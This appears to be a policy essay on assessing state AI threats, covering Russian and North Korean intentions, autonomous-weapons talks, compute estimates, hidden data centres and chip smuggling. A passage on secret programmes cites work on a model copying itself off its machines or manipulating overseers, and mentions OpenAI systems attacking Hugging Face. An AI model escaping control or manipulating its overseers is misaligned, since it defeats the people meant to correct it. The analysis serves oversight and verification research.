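Every estimate of harm from AI is the difference between two forecasts, one with the technology and one without it. The forecast without it is seldom peaceful. The Estonian service estimates that Russia raised its output of artillery ammunition from 400,000 rounds in 2021 to about 7 million in 2025 by reopening idle capacity and investing in the production chain. An analyst who noticed only that Russian forces had become deadlier over those years and had begun to use AI could attribute to AI the harm that the extra shells had caused.

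A fair baseline also accounts for how the state would adapt without AI. A propaganda office without language models, for example, would hire more writers. AI's contribution is then partly a saving in wages and partly work that no affordable number of people could have done, such as reading every message in the country. The right comparison depends on what the assessment is for. To judge what AI has contributed so far, the assessor compares the state's record with an estimate of what it would have done without any AI. A minister deciding whether to block a shipment of chips needs to compare what the state could do with the shipment and what it could do with the chips it already has.

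The probability of a harm depends on the period assessed. A harm with a steady 5% chance each year has about a 23% chance of occurring over five years, so a judgement that doesn't state its period can make the same risk sound reassuring or alarming. The period also affects how much weight to give different evidence. Over the next few months, an army can do little beyond what it is already equipped for, and its government's intentions decide most of the outcome. Over five years, capability deserves more weight, because the government may change its mind or fall while the factories and trained units remain.

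This rule holds less well for AI, since a state can improve its software overnight with a download. The Estonian service, writing about the protection of classified information, warns that risk assessments go out of date quickly, and assessments of state AI programmes do so even faster. Assessors could make one estimate for the coming year and a more conditional one for three to five years, each with a date for revision.

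### Judging intentions

Evidence of a state's intentions varies in how hard it is to fake, and declared policy is the easiest. A speech on military AI by Kim Jong Un may be meant to frighten Seoul or to hurry his engineers, and it doesn't commit him to anything. Budgets are better evidence, because money spent on one thing can't be spent on another, though governments hide military spending under civilian headings and a data centre can serve almost any purpose.

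The way a state organises itself shows an assessor what it expects to keep doing. Vladimir Putin ordered a separate branch for unmanned systems in autumn 2025, and the Estonian service expects the reform to produce around 190 battalions. A government does not give thousands of officers a new career just for publicity. Smaller changes can be informative too. Some North Korean embassies have created posts for science and technology attachés, and the service has published a list of what the regime wants from abroad, which includes artificial intelligence and data technologies as well as anti-fouling paint, seeds and electric tractors. The list shows that Pyongyang is trying to acquire AI, but not that AI takes priority over the other items.

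Exercises show which war an army is practising for and whether its officers let the software act or only watch it, although armies stage some exercises for foreign audiences. Actual use is the strongest evidence, but a state that uses autonomous drones against a weaker neighbour might not use them against an alliance that can retaliate.

A state's capabilities limit what it can do, but they are a poor guide to what it wants, because governments with opposite aims build many of the same things. For example, an analyst might think there is a 5% chance that a country is planning an attack, then see a new drone factory in satellite pictures. The analyst believes there is a 90% chance that a country planning an attack would build such a factory, and an 80% chance that a country afraid of being attacked would. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability, the factory raises the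 estimate from 5% to only about 5.6%. Moving stocks of blood to the border would be much stronger evidence. If 60% of countries about to attack do that and only 3% of the others do, it would raise the estimate from 5% to about 51%.

The Estonian Foreign Intelligence Service assesses capability and intention separately in its report of February 2026. Its director general, Kaupo Rosin, writes that Russia has no intention of attacking Estonia or any other NATO member in the coming year, and he expects to reach a similar judgement the year after. His analysts also describe a growing Russian force. The Baltic Fleet has formed a regiment of unmanned naval strike vehicles, and the Leningrad Military District has formed a drone regiment. Both are close to Estonia and are now receiving staff and weapons. The service concludes from the ammunition figures that Russia is highly likely preparing for a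 future conflict. This is consistent with Rosin's judgement, because a state can prepare for a later war without intending to start one this year.

Rosin expects restraint because the defensive efforts of Estonia and other European countries force Moscow to weigh its risks with great care. The judgement about Russian intentions thus depends partly on what Estonia does, and an Estonian government that cut its defence budget because of this judgement would remove the grounds for it.

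Intelligence services have wrongly assumed before that the prospect of heavy losses would restrain a state. After the invasion of Ukraine in 2022, General Thierry Burkhard, then chief of the French defence staff, admitted that French services had doubted it would happen because conquest would bring Russia such heavy losses. Rosin's argument is similar, but it is stronger in one respect, because Russia has by his service's count lost around a million soldiers killed or severely injured and has much less to spare. The argument also appears to run against the service's interest, since an agency that wants its country to keep spending on defence could have emphasised the danger more.

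### Accidents and loss of control

Rosin also warns against seeing a cunning plan behind every incident, when the cause is often coincidence. An assessor who considers only capability, intention and opportunity is prone to that mistake. Such an assessor is also prone to the opposite mistake of leaving out accidents, because the estimated threat is zero whenever intention is zero.

Autonomous weapons can go wrong without any malfunction. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) defines them as weapons that select and apply force to targets without human intervention, and its *A key opportunity to prevent the development of unacceptable autonomous weapons* warns that their users probably will not know who or what they will strike. Older systems with much less autonomy have already killed the wrong people. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot air-defence batteries, which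 identified targets largely automatically, shot down a British and an American aircraft, killing three airmen. Software can also spread one error to many weapons. A gunner who mistakes a tractor for a tank fires one gun at it, but if a software update contains that mistake, every drone with the update may attack tractors on the same day.

War adds pressure for speed. When the enemy changes its jamming every few weeks, an army that tests its software thoroughly will field it late. ABC News' *UN and Red Cross step up call for international rules* reports that in August 2026 the UN and the ICRC declared that a race towards greater autonomy in weapons was already well underway. Speed also erodes human control in armies that formally keep it. An operator who approves 30 targets an hour has two minutes for each, but one who approves 300 has only twelve seconds. An assessor who learns only that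 a human approves every strike therefore knows little about how much control that human has.

The pressure is greatest in nuclear command, where leaders may have only minutes to decide. In September 1983 a Soviet early-warning system reported five incoming American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged it a false alarm, partly because a real first strike would have involved far more missiles. Better software might have rejected the signal, but no country has ever recorded a real nuclear missile attack, so the designers of any such system would have to train it on simulations and could never test it on a real attack. Promising that a human will make the final decision does not remove this difficulty, because that person would still rely on the software to tell whether an attack was under way.

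In a secret development programme, harm can begin before anyone releases a model. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, considers a hypothetical US government project to build artificial general intelligence. A thief could steal the weights while only insiders were using the model, or the developers could misuse it. A powerful enough model could copy itself off the project's machines or manipulate its overseers before training had finished. Hastings-Woodhouse therefore proposes that staff report to the leadership at fixed intervals, whenever compute grows by a set amount, and whenever a model shows any ability on a set list. Both engineers and leaders could call an emergency pause, and there would be a protected way to object to decisions.

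An outsider could ask any state about the same points, such as who can stop a training run and what happens to an engineer who reports a failure. For most state programmes, nobody abroad could answer these questions.

Barnett and Scher rate the risk of losing control as high both in a US national project and in lightly regulated companies, and they rate the risk of war as higher in the national project. These are their own judgements, and readers will discount them if they doubt the pair's view that loss of control is the default outcome of building superhuman AI soon. The comparison is harder to dismiss, since a government doesn't become careful just because it takes over a project. A state that trains no frontier models faces a more ordinary danger: poorly trained operators may give an agent running on downloaded weights access to real networks or weapons. OpenAI's systems attacked Hugging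 Face even though some of the world's most experienced engineers were in charge of them.

Outsiders may not learn that a state programme has had an accident. After the Chernobyl reactor exploded in April 1986, the Soviet government kept silent for more than two days, until radiation set off alarms at a Swedish power station. A failed experiment with an AI model produces nothing that a neighbouring country could measure, unless the model reaches foreign networks.

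An assessor who finds no sign of safety testing shouldn't conclude that there isn't any. Autocrats have strong reasons to want weapons that obey them, and some may restrict autonomy as a result, but their subordinates have equally strong reasons to hide failures. Assessors can find some indirect evidence in how the state handled earlier accidents, what its engineers publish and how captured weapons behave once they lose their communications link. Where that evidence runs out, they should record safety practice as "unknown".

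### The UN talks on autonomous weapons

A treaty could give assessors declared limits to check a state against, but there is no binding treaty specifically on autonomous weapons. Governments have discussed one for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 agreement with separate protocols for particular weapons, such as blinding lasers. Its 128 member states make decisions by consensus, so any of them can block one. According to Jurist's *Autonomous weapons prompt renewed push for binding global rules* (2026), the UN and the ICRC want to ban autonomous weapons whose effects the operator cannot predict and those that target people.

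Support had grown before the convention's review conference in November 2026. In 2023 the members had told a group of experts to formulate elements of an instrument without settling its legal nature. By September 2026, more than 70 states accepted the group's work as a basis for negotiations (Automated Decision Research, *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE*, 2026). In October Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador who was to chair the relevant committee, proposed fifteen days of negotiations in each of the next two years and a draft protocol by 2028. On 29 October, 163 countries voted for a UN resolution on the subject (Løvold, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*, 2026).

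The conference ran into the early hours of Saturday 21 November. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the draft text changed overnight. At about two o'clock, the draft called for states to "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases. By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the phrase about prohibitions and restrictions was gone.

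The expert group now has 2027 and 2028 to draft an instrument by consensus, and states will decide only afterwards whether it is binding. The United States had argued for voluntary norms, while Russia maintained that existing humanitarian law already covers these weapons, according to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). Israel also opposed binding rules, which around 100 countries wanted (Geo News' *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026)). The Swiss foreign ministry called the result a significant step forward, and the ICRC regretted it. Løvold's reading that Russia and the United States can each veto any move to binding rules in this forum follows from the consensus rule. Whether they will do so in 2028 is less certain. An unnamed diplomat who attended the talks said that a protocol "remains a possibility",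 according to a news-agency report carried by Geo News.

Russia's conduct in Geneva is evidence that Moscow wants to keep its freedom to use autonomous weapons. It is weak evidence of any particular plan for using them, because the United States and Israel also resisted binding rules, and the three countries have very different wars in mind. Even the protocol that Schialer proposed would have covered only some of the harms on the list. The convention deals with conventional weapons, so the protocol would not have covered AI in nuclear command, surveillance or propaganda.

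## Estimating what a state can train with its own resources

Training a large model takes an enormous amount of arithmetic. A state has only so many chips, and each chip can only work so fast, so an assessor can put an upper limit on the largest model the state could train by itself:

training compute = number of chips × peak speed per chip × utilisation × time

Utilisation is the share of peak speed that the chips achieve over the whole run. They lose the rest while they wait for data, exchange results with other chips or sit idle after a failure.

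The formula works for a known case, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. Meta trained this open-weight model, released in July 2024, on 16,000 Nvidia H100 chips, and the run took 4 × 10^25 FLOP, according to Asterisk's *Can We Build a Five Gigawatt Data Center?*. An H100 can perform 989 trillion operations a second at the precision Meta used. At 40% utilisation, the formula gives a run of about 73 days, which is normal for a model of that size. The H100 has since become a common unit of computing capacity. A site with 1,000 "H100-equivalents" has chips of any make that together match the speed of 1,000 H100s.

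### The four terms and their errors

The number of chips is usually the hardest term to establish. Customs declarations and public tenders sometimes give the model and quantity, but they miss smuggled chips and computing that a state rents abroad. Industry insiders are another source. In March 2025, www1.ru's *AI Market in Russia Lacks Video Cards* (2025) put the number of graphics processors in Russian data centres at about 10,000. Executives at two companies, Rostelecom and MTS Web Services, thought the country would need 70,000 by 2030. Both companies sell computing capacity and would benefit if the state helped to pay for more, so they have little reason to exaggerate what already exists, though they may not know what the armed forces own.

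If nobody publishes a count, the assessor can estimate it from electricity use. Almost all the power that enters a data centre becomes heat, and the equipment that removes the heat stands outdoors or on the roof. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* explains how the research group estimates the capacity of large sites by combining satellite pictures of their chillers with permits and hardware specifications. For a site in Nebraska, Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* gives 199,000 H100-equivalents, 237 megawatts of power for the computers and a capital cost of $9 billion. TechSpot reports that the group's capacity estimates can vary by a factor of two depending on how fast the cooling fans turn, so these figures are approximate.

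Estimating the number of chips from a site's power use adds another error. Parshall (2026), in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, calculates that an H100 draws about 1.6 kilowatts, including its share of server and cooling power. A 32-megawatt site could therefore run about 20,000 H100s. With one of Nvidia's newer liquid-cooled designs, the same supply would run the equivalent of about 34,000 H100s.

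Once the assessor knows the chip, its peak speed is easy to look up, but the specification sheet lists several figures. Nvidia's highest figure for the H100, 3,958 trillion operations a second, is for very low-precision arithmetic and assumes a shortcut for skipping zeros that developers seldom use in training. The figure halves without the shortcut and halves again at the 16-bit precision Meta used. For the 64-bit arithmetic used in scientific computing, it is 67 trillion, about a sixtieth of the highest figure.

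Utilisation varies much less. Skilled teams reach about 40%, and a team with mixed chips or slow connections might manage half of that.

A training run has a practical maximum length because it keeps the chips and methods it started with. If it lasts too long, a rival who starts later with better ones will overtake it. In Parshall's formula, the longest run worth starting is one divided by the combined yearly growth rates of hardware performance per dollar, algorithmic efficiency and spending. At current rates, that is about four and a half months. If growth slowed to what a strict treaty might allow, it would be about two years. A state that cannot buy new chips is closer to the second case and could sensibly train for longer than a commercial lab would.

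Suppose the assessor knows the number of chips to within a factor of 2, utilisation to within 1.3 and the length of the run to within 1.5. If these errors are independent, the estimate of training compute is good to within a factor of about 2.3, which is enough to tell a frontier programme from a minor one. A mistake about numerical precision can cause a far larger error than these three combined.

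### Russia's exaflop

Russia's national AI strategy, which Vladimir Putin updated in February 2024, sets a target of raising the country's computing capacity from 0.073 exaflop to 1 exaflop by 2030, according to CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*. An exaflop is a speed, 10^18 operations a second. Ninety days contain about 7.8 million seconds, so a run that used the whole exaflop at 40% utilisation would perform

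10^18 × 0.4 × 7.8 × 10^6 ≈ 3.1 × 10^24 FLOP

The same calculation for 0.073 exaflop gives 2.3 × 10^23 FLOP. Both results fall below 10^25 FLOP, the training compute above which the EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk. From these results alone, an assessor would conclude that even if Russia met its target, it could not train a model with a tenth of the compute Meta used in 2024.

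That conclusion holds only if the target counts operations at the precision used for AI. Precision is the number of binary digits a chip uses to store each number. Simulations of weather or nuclear explosions need 64, because small rounding errors accumulate. Neural networks tolerate 16 or fewer, and modern chips handle these shorter numbers much faster. An H100 is about 15 times faster at 16 bits than at 64. If the Russian exaflop is a 64-bit figure, the same machines could therefore put about 4.6 × 10^25 FLOP into a 90-day run, well above the EU threshold. The target would then mean about 15,000 H100s instead of about 1,000. (The factor of 15 is specific to the chip. It is about 4 for the AMD accelerators in the American supercomputer Frontier and around 60 for Nvidia's B200.)

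CSIS reports the target without stating its numerical precision, but the baseline strongly suggests 64 bits. The TOP500, a twice-yearly list of the world's fastest supercomputers, ranks machines by Linpack, a test in 64-bit arithmetic. The November 2022 list included seven Russian machines, with scores totalling about 73.7 petaflops, or 0.0737 exaflop. The strategy's other baselines, such as the number of AI graduates, also date from 2022. Adding up Linpack scores is an established method among Russian specialists too. *Ноябрь 2022* (Abramov and Abramov, 2023), a survey of the supercomputer industry, recommends comparing countries by total performance instead of by number of machines.

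The industry's chip count supports the same conclusion. Ten thousand of Nvidia's A100s, an older chip that is popular in Russia, would deliver about 3 exaflops at 16-bit precision. If the target counted 16-bit operations across the country's data centres, Russia would have reached about three times the target by March 2025, when its executives were complaining of a shortage.

If the planners did count Linpack scores, even 4.6 × 10^25 is slightly too low, because machines do not reach their peak speed on that test. Russia's fastest listed machine scored 21.5 petaflops against a theoretical peak of 29.5. At the same ratio, the target would allow about 6.3 × 10^25 FLOP.

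It is just as easy to overestimate a machine's speed. Moscow State University announced a machine of "400 AI petaflops", which seems to make it almost 19 times as fast as the one that scored 21.5. Tom's Hardware's *Russian 400 AI PetaFLOPS Supercomputer for AI Comes Online* suggests that the 400 may be a 16-bit figure. If so, and if the machine uses chips like the A100, its 64-bit peak would be about 25 petaflops, a little below the other machine's peak. The university did not specify the precision. According to a supercomputer executive quoted in T-invariant's *Sunny Peak of Sparrow Hills* (2024), the machine's operators decided against submitting it to the TOP500.

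Commercial AI labs now rarely publish their training compute, so the frontier figure is also an estimate. Outside estimates put xAI's Grok 4, from July 2025, at around 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* estimates that frontier training compute grows around fivefold a year. If that rate has held, the largest training runs of late 2026 are near 5 × 10^27 FLOP.

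| Training run | FLOP |
|---|---|
| Russia's baseline of 0.073 exaflop, if 16-bit | 2.3 × 10^23 |
| Russia's target of 1 exaflop, if 16-bit | 3.1 × 10^24 |
| Russia's baseline, if 64-bit | 3.4 × 10^24 |
| EU threshold for systemic risk | 1 × 10^25 |
| Llama 3.1 405B (2024) | 4 × 10^25 |
| Russia's target, if 64-bit | 4.6 × 10^25 |
| Google's Omaha site | 6.1 × 10^26 |
| Largest runs of late 2026, by extrapolation | about 5 × 10^27 |

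*The rows for Russia and Omaha assume 90 days at 40% utilisation, with H100-type chips for the 64-bit rows.*

On the more generous reading, Russia could by 2030 train a model roughly equivalent to Llama 3.1 405B, which anyone can already download. A two-year training run would use about 3.8 × 10^26 FLOP, still less than one Google site could do in three months.

Even this assumes the state could use every machine at once. The country's top supercomputers belong to Yandex, Sber, MTS and Moscow State University, and some already run at full capacity, according to Tom's Hardware's *Russian government to issue grants enabling companies and researchers to rent supercomputers*. Taking them over for 90 days would halt the owners' work. Distance between the machines is less of an obstacle than it used to be, because a method called DiLoCo lets each site train its own copy of the model and exchange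 updates only occasionally. Parshall's simulations suggest that splitting a large run this way adds little to the total compute needed unless there are many sites with little memory and slow links.

### How large a hidden data centre could be

An official target covers only the machines a government is willing to mention. Satellite images can reveal some of the others if the sites are large enough. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) estimates that outsiders could find most sites of about 10,000 H100-equivalents, or 10 megawatts, if nobody had tried to hide them. A site of that size fits into 2,000 square metres but needs cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers, which look odd on such a small building. At 1,000 H100-equivalents, air-cooled units like those on a hospital are enough, and 100 H100-equivalents fit into a 12-metre shipping container.

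The limit of 10,000 comes from a single test of a program Joshua Clymer built to recognise data centres in satellite pictures. It identified every data centre above 10 megawatts in the sample and none of the four below that size. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that this is limited evidence and that intelligence agencies may be able to do better.

The test also measured recognition, which is easier than search. A program that can identify a data centre in a picture still needs someone to choose the picture. Epoch AI found some Amazon data centres in Madison County, Mississippi, by reading that the company had built there and then looking for buildings like those at a known site in Indiana. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, Epoch AI has located facilities with only 15% of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips, although their owners mostly aren't hiding them. (TechSpot gives 15%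 as the share that remains hidden, apparently reversing the figure.) The group concentrates on large sites, and it told 404 Media (*Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*) that the many sites below 100 megawatts could add up to significant computing power. An assessor who has found no data centre in a country should therefore report how much of the country anyone has searched.

Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out that a government actively concealing its work could hide a site of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they think hiding one at the upper end would be difficult. According to the training formula, 10,000 H100s could perform about 3.1 × 10^25 FLOP in a 90-day run, and 100,000 could perform ten times as much. A state could therefore exceed the EU threshold at a site that outsiders might well miss, but it could hardly match the current frontier there.

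A state might put such a site underground or under water. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) concludes that an underwater site could support a training run on 100,000 H100-equivalents, but at a cost that makes sense only for an operator who values concealment above everything else. Mines and excavated caverns are more practical because technicians can reach the machines. Once built, an underground site would probably be easier to detect than one on the seabed, but its construction would be easier to disguise because the digging can pass for mining or civil engineering.

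Someone who can read electricity records can detect much smaller sites. Parshall calculates that 16 H100s draw about 26 kilowatts around the clock, as much as 20 American households, and that this load stands out because most businesses use far less power at night. Hiding a run of 10^26 FLOP in groups of this size would take about 130 groups. If each group shared a larger business's electricity meter, inspectors in the United States would have a 95% chance of finding at least one within two years by visiting fewer than 3,000 sites a year.

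These results assume that the inspectors trust the meters and can enter the buildings. A foreign service trying to find a Russian state data centre could do neither, and the grid operator might be helping to hide it. A modest AI site could also be mistaken for an illegal cryptocurrency mine, since mining machines run day and night too. Parshall cites a TASS report from May 2026 that Russia's energy ministry estimated illegal mining in the North Caucasus at 300 megawatts. By Parshall's figures, that much power would supply about 185,000 H100s.

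For these reasons, Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, prefer tracking chips from the factory to searching for secret data centres. Very few companies can make advanced chips, whereas a data centre can look like a warehouse. Chip records also put an upper limit on the size of any hidden cluster. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the 20.2 million chips to the companies that own them, and Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work would leave about a million unaccounted for worldwide. No hidden cluster could be larger than that, and any that exist are surely much smaller.

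### Money, data, algorithms and people

Money probably doesn't limit Russia at the scale of its target. At about $25,000 each, 15,000 H100s would cost $375 million, and under the strategy, Russian companies are expected to invest about $11 billion a year in AI by 2030. Sanctions, however, make the chips hard to buy at any price. Money would matter a great deal for a programme aimed at the frontier, because $11 billion would pay for little more than one site like Google's in Omaha.

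The amount of text required can be estimated from the compute. Training compute is roughly six times the number of parameters, or weights, multiplied by the number of tokens, or word fragments, in the training data. For Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens, this gives 3.8 × 10^25 operations, close to the reported figure. A Russian run of 4.6 × 10^25 operations would need a similar amount of text. Russian developers, like others, can collect most of it from the public internet. Military data is scarcer. CSIS finds that Russian companies with both civilian and military customers develop AI faster than purely defence-oriented ones, partly because they have larger and more varied datasets.

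Better algorithms let developers reach the same capability with less compute. Parshall assumes that the compute needed currently falls about threefold a year. A team using methods two years out of date would need about nine times as much compute, so Russia's 4.6 × 10^25 would be equivalent to only about 5 × 10^24 with current methods. This is a pessimistic case, because researchers publish many of their improvements and anyone can study an open-weight model.

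A state could also develop new methods with little equipment. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites an analysis which found that researchers used fewer than eight H100-equivalents to develop about half of the innovations in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. No known detection method would find a group using so little hardware. However, many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large models, so a state without a large cluster would struggle to find out which of its methods were worth using.

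Few people can do this work. Scher thinks the number of researchers relevant to frontier AI is plausibly in the thousands or tens of thousands worldwide. Russia plans to graduate 15,500 AI specialists a year by 2030, up from 3,048 in 2022. Most of them will learn to apply existing models, so whether Russia has a few hundred engineers who have trained a large model is a better guide to its prospects than the number of graduates.

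### What publication counts can show

Scientific papers are one of the few public signs of who is working on AI in a closed country. 38 North's *North Korea's International Network for Artificial Intelligence Research* searched a database of peer-reviewed literature from 2017 to 2023 for about 800 technical terms. China had the most papers, about 860,000, and the United States came second. North Korea had 161 and ranked 145th out of 160 countries. Even per head, China published about a hundred times as many papers as North Korea.

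Hyuk Kim warns in the study that the number of papers is not proportional to technical capability. The database undercounts North Korean work because it omits domestic journals that often publish AI research, including the journal of Kim Il Sung University. The search terms also include general statistical methods, which inflates every country's count with papers that are not strictly about AI. Military laboratories have good reason to keep their best results secret, so the count measures the openness of North Korean science better than the skill of its hackers.

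The names and subjects in the papers are more useful than the number of papers. About 70 had Chinese co-authors, several of them at universities near the border. A 2017 paper used a neural network to control a motor for industrial robots without the usual sensors, and Kim notes that drones also use this type of motor. An analyst can follow up such a paper by asking who trained its authors, whether they have since stopped publishing, and who paid for the work.

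Counts from different sources are seldom comparable. *В 2024 году публикации по теме «Искусственный интеллект» превысили контрольные значения*, from Russia's Ministry of Science and Higher Education, reports 165 Russian AI papers in top-quartile journals (the plan was 90) and 111 at leading conferences in 2024. The journal figure can't be compared directly with North Korea's 161, because it covers a single year and only the best journals. The strategy's goal for 2030 is 450 papers of each kind per year. Such targets also make the counts weaker evidence, because researchers can help meet them by relabelling work as AI or splitting one result into several papers.

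### National shares of compute and country indices

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) estimated that in March 2025 the United States hosted about 75% of global AI supercomputer performance and China about 15%, leaving about 10% for all other countries. China's share had been about 40% at the start of 2022, but the data were too patchy to establish whether the decline was real. According to the paper, a supercomputer's location also does not show who owns it or who can use it, since many are available through the cloud.

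Chinese official figures are hard to reconcile with the chip records. *China plans to quadruple computing power for AI*, a report on the industry ministry's new five-year plan, gives the country's "intelligent computing" capacity as 2,185 exaflops at the end of June 2026, with a target of 9,800 by 2030. If these are 16-bit exaflops, as is usual in Chinese statistics, the June figure equals about 2.2 million H100s. Epoch AI's records, as Koopmanschap and Barten cite them, list 1.12 million chips for China. The two figures may differ in date and in which older or domestic chips they include, and local officials may have overstated their capacity. An assessor should give a range that covers both.

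Uncertainty about the types of processors in Russia hardly affects estimates of its share of the world's frontier AI chips. Even if all 10,000 processors that the industry counted there in 2025 were H100s, they would be about one in 2,000 of the world's total.

Governments tend to quote whichever ranking suits them. Deputy Prime Minister Dmitry Chernyshenko has claimed that Russia is among the top ten countries in supercomputers (www1.ru, 2024). The TOP500 is a poor basis for any such claim about AI, because owners choose whether to submit a machine, most commercial AI clusters are missing and the test uses 64-bit arithmetic. Counting entries is even worse, because the machines differ so much in performance. Abramov and Abramov show that the fastest machine on the November 2022 list had 22.7% of the total performance, more than the slowest 363 combined.

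Composite indices, such as Stanford University's Global AI Vibrancy Tool and Tortoise Media's Global AI Index, combine dozens of measures, including papers, investment, talent and infrastructure, into one score. The ranking depends on how those measures are weighted. Suppose country A scores 80 for chips and 20 for papers, and country B scores 40 and 70. With equal weights, B leads by 55 to 50. If chips count double, A leads by 60 to 50. Both rankings are valid, but only the second helps to estimate which country could train the larger model. These indices also rate whole economies, so they are of little use for judging what an army has in use, and neither includes North Korea.

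*An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026) lists each country's scientific supercomputers, private clusters and cloud regions in separate columns of a table instead of combining them into a single score. It also warns against treating a commercial cloud region as equivalent to a scientific supercomputer. The table cannot be used to rank countries, but an assessor can check each entry, find out which chips the machine contains and put them into the training formula.

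## Tracing the chips, computing power and models a state gets from abroad

A state can use models it could never have trained. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on 16,000 H100s, but eight H100s can run it if the user compresses the weights to 8 bits each. An assessor who counted only the chips in Russian data centres would therefore badly underestimate what a Russian agency can do.

APT28, a hacking unit of Russian military intelligence, used malware that got its commands during a break-in from Qwen2.5-Coder, a Chinese open-weight model. The model ran on Hugging Face's servers, so the unit needed no AI chips of its own. KCSI, a centre for the study of intelligence at King's College London, cites this as evidence that Russia cannot develop an equivalent model. The case is better evidence that the unit didn't have to wait for one, since hackers might choose a foreign service for convenience even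 if Russia's Sber offered something as good.

A state can get AI from abroad by seven main routes, and each leaves different evidence in different hands.

| Route | Trace it leaves | Who holds the evidence | Control meant to close it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Downloading open weights | Download records; later, signs of the model in malware or captured equipment | Hosting sites, security firms, defence laboratories | Practically none |
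| Smuggling chips | Shipping documents, payments, serial numbers | Customs, banks, chip sellers, courts | Export licences and inspections |
| Renting computing abroad | Contracts, bills, customer records | Cloud providers and data-centre owners | US licence rule of November 2026 |
| Using commercial services under false identities | Account, payment and request records | Model companies and resellers | Regional bans, identity checks, account closures |
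| Distillation | Many similar requests across linked accounts | Model companies and cloud providers | Terms of use, detection, altered answers |
| Theft of weights or know-how | Access logs, copied files | The victim company, police, courts | Company security, criminal law |
| Transfers from partner states | Captured equipment, trade data, official visits | Defence laboratories, customs, intelligence services | Sanctions, interception of shipments |

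These routes are often combined. A Chinese company can rent American chips in Malaysia, use them to train a model partly on an American model's answers, and publish the weights, which a Russian unit can then download. An assessor who scored each step as a separate gain would count the same ability several times.

### Ready-made models

Downloading an open-weight model is the easiest route and the hardest to observe. The hosting site may record the download, but anyone can pass the file on. The US came closest to a control in January 2025 with the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licences to export some unpublished model weights but did not cover published ones. In November 2026 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs US export controls, formally rescinded most of that rule, including the part on weights, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS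 Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). An assessor can assume that every government has the best open-weight models and concentrate on finding out who uses them.

Closed models require an account. KCSI cites reports by Google and OpenAI that Russian state-backed hackers used Gemini and ChatGPT to research targets and work on malware. The companies' request logs are good evidence, but a company has to notice the account first. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes how the company used network addresses, payment methods and the timing of requests to trace about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to three Chinese labs. Some of the records led to individual researchers. A hacking unit that wants help with one program a week produces no such pattern, so the unit's absence from company reports is weak evidence that it isn't using their models.

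A thief can also take a model's weights or the knowledge of how to train it. The evidence is in the victim's access logs and reaches the public mainly through the courts. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports that in 2024 the US Justice Department indicted a former Google engineer on charges of stealing AI trade secrets and sharing them with two Chinese companies. Such an indictment describes what one person allegedly took, but not whether the recipients could use it. A company may also never notice that its model was stolen, because copying a model leaves the original in place.

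### Smuggled chips

Chips leave more records than files do, but investigators usually read those records late. *5G CATS* (2026), a technical proposal for authorising chips over mobile networks, describes two Californian cases. In August 2025 prosecutors charged two people with sending Nvidia processors to China through Singapore and Malaysia between October 2022 and July 2025. Law360's *Feds Claim Calif. Man Smuggled $300M In Servers To China* reports the October 2026 arrest of a company owner accused of helping to move more than $300 million worth of servers. Investigators reconstructed both diversions from shipping and payment records months or years afterwards. These are still allegations, and even if the courts confirm them, they will show only what China acquired some time ago through the people who were caught.

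*5G CATS* also cites an estimate that $1 billion worth of Nvidia processors reached restricted destinations in the three months to July 2025. At $25,000 per H100, that would buy up to 40,000 chips in one quarter, while Russia's whole computing target for 2030 is about 15,000 on the more generous reading. The prosecutions concern China and do not show that Russia drew on the same supply. But a much smaller buyer could meet its needs from a fraction of that flow too small to be noticed.

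The way companies sell chips makes them hard to track. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, explain that a few large distributors supply Nvidia's chips to many small resellers around the world. Nvidia is not liable for what happens after a resale unless it has "knowledge" of a planned diversion, though it must investigate warning signs. Exporters file shipment details that BIS and customs can read, but these records show what a customer has received over time and not what it still has on site.

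Inspectors can check equipment in person, but they can be fooled. In a 2026 indictment, prosecutors accuse three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro of showing inspectors non-working replicas after the real machines had gone to China. EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026) mentions an inspection involving 2,107 servers, along with relabelled goods and companies that appeared legitimate. Avellar and Grunewald want inspectors to check that the equipment runs. They also say that BIS has too little money for routine visits, and that the $450 million the administration has requested for 2027 would not fully cover the shortfall.

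Their cheaper proposal is to measure how quickly a chip answers a trusted server. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip with a round-trip time of 4 milliseconds to a server in Singapore is at most about 400 kilometres from it. A slow reply doesn't prove that the chip is farther away, since networks also cause delays, but it gives inspectors a reason to visit. The method can't locate a chip in a crate or a warehouse.

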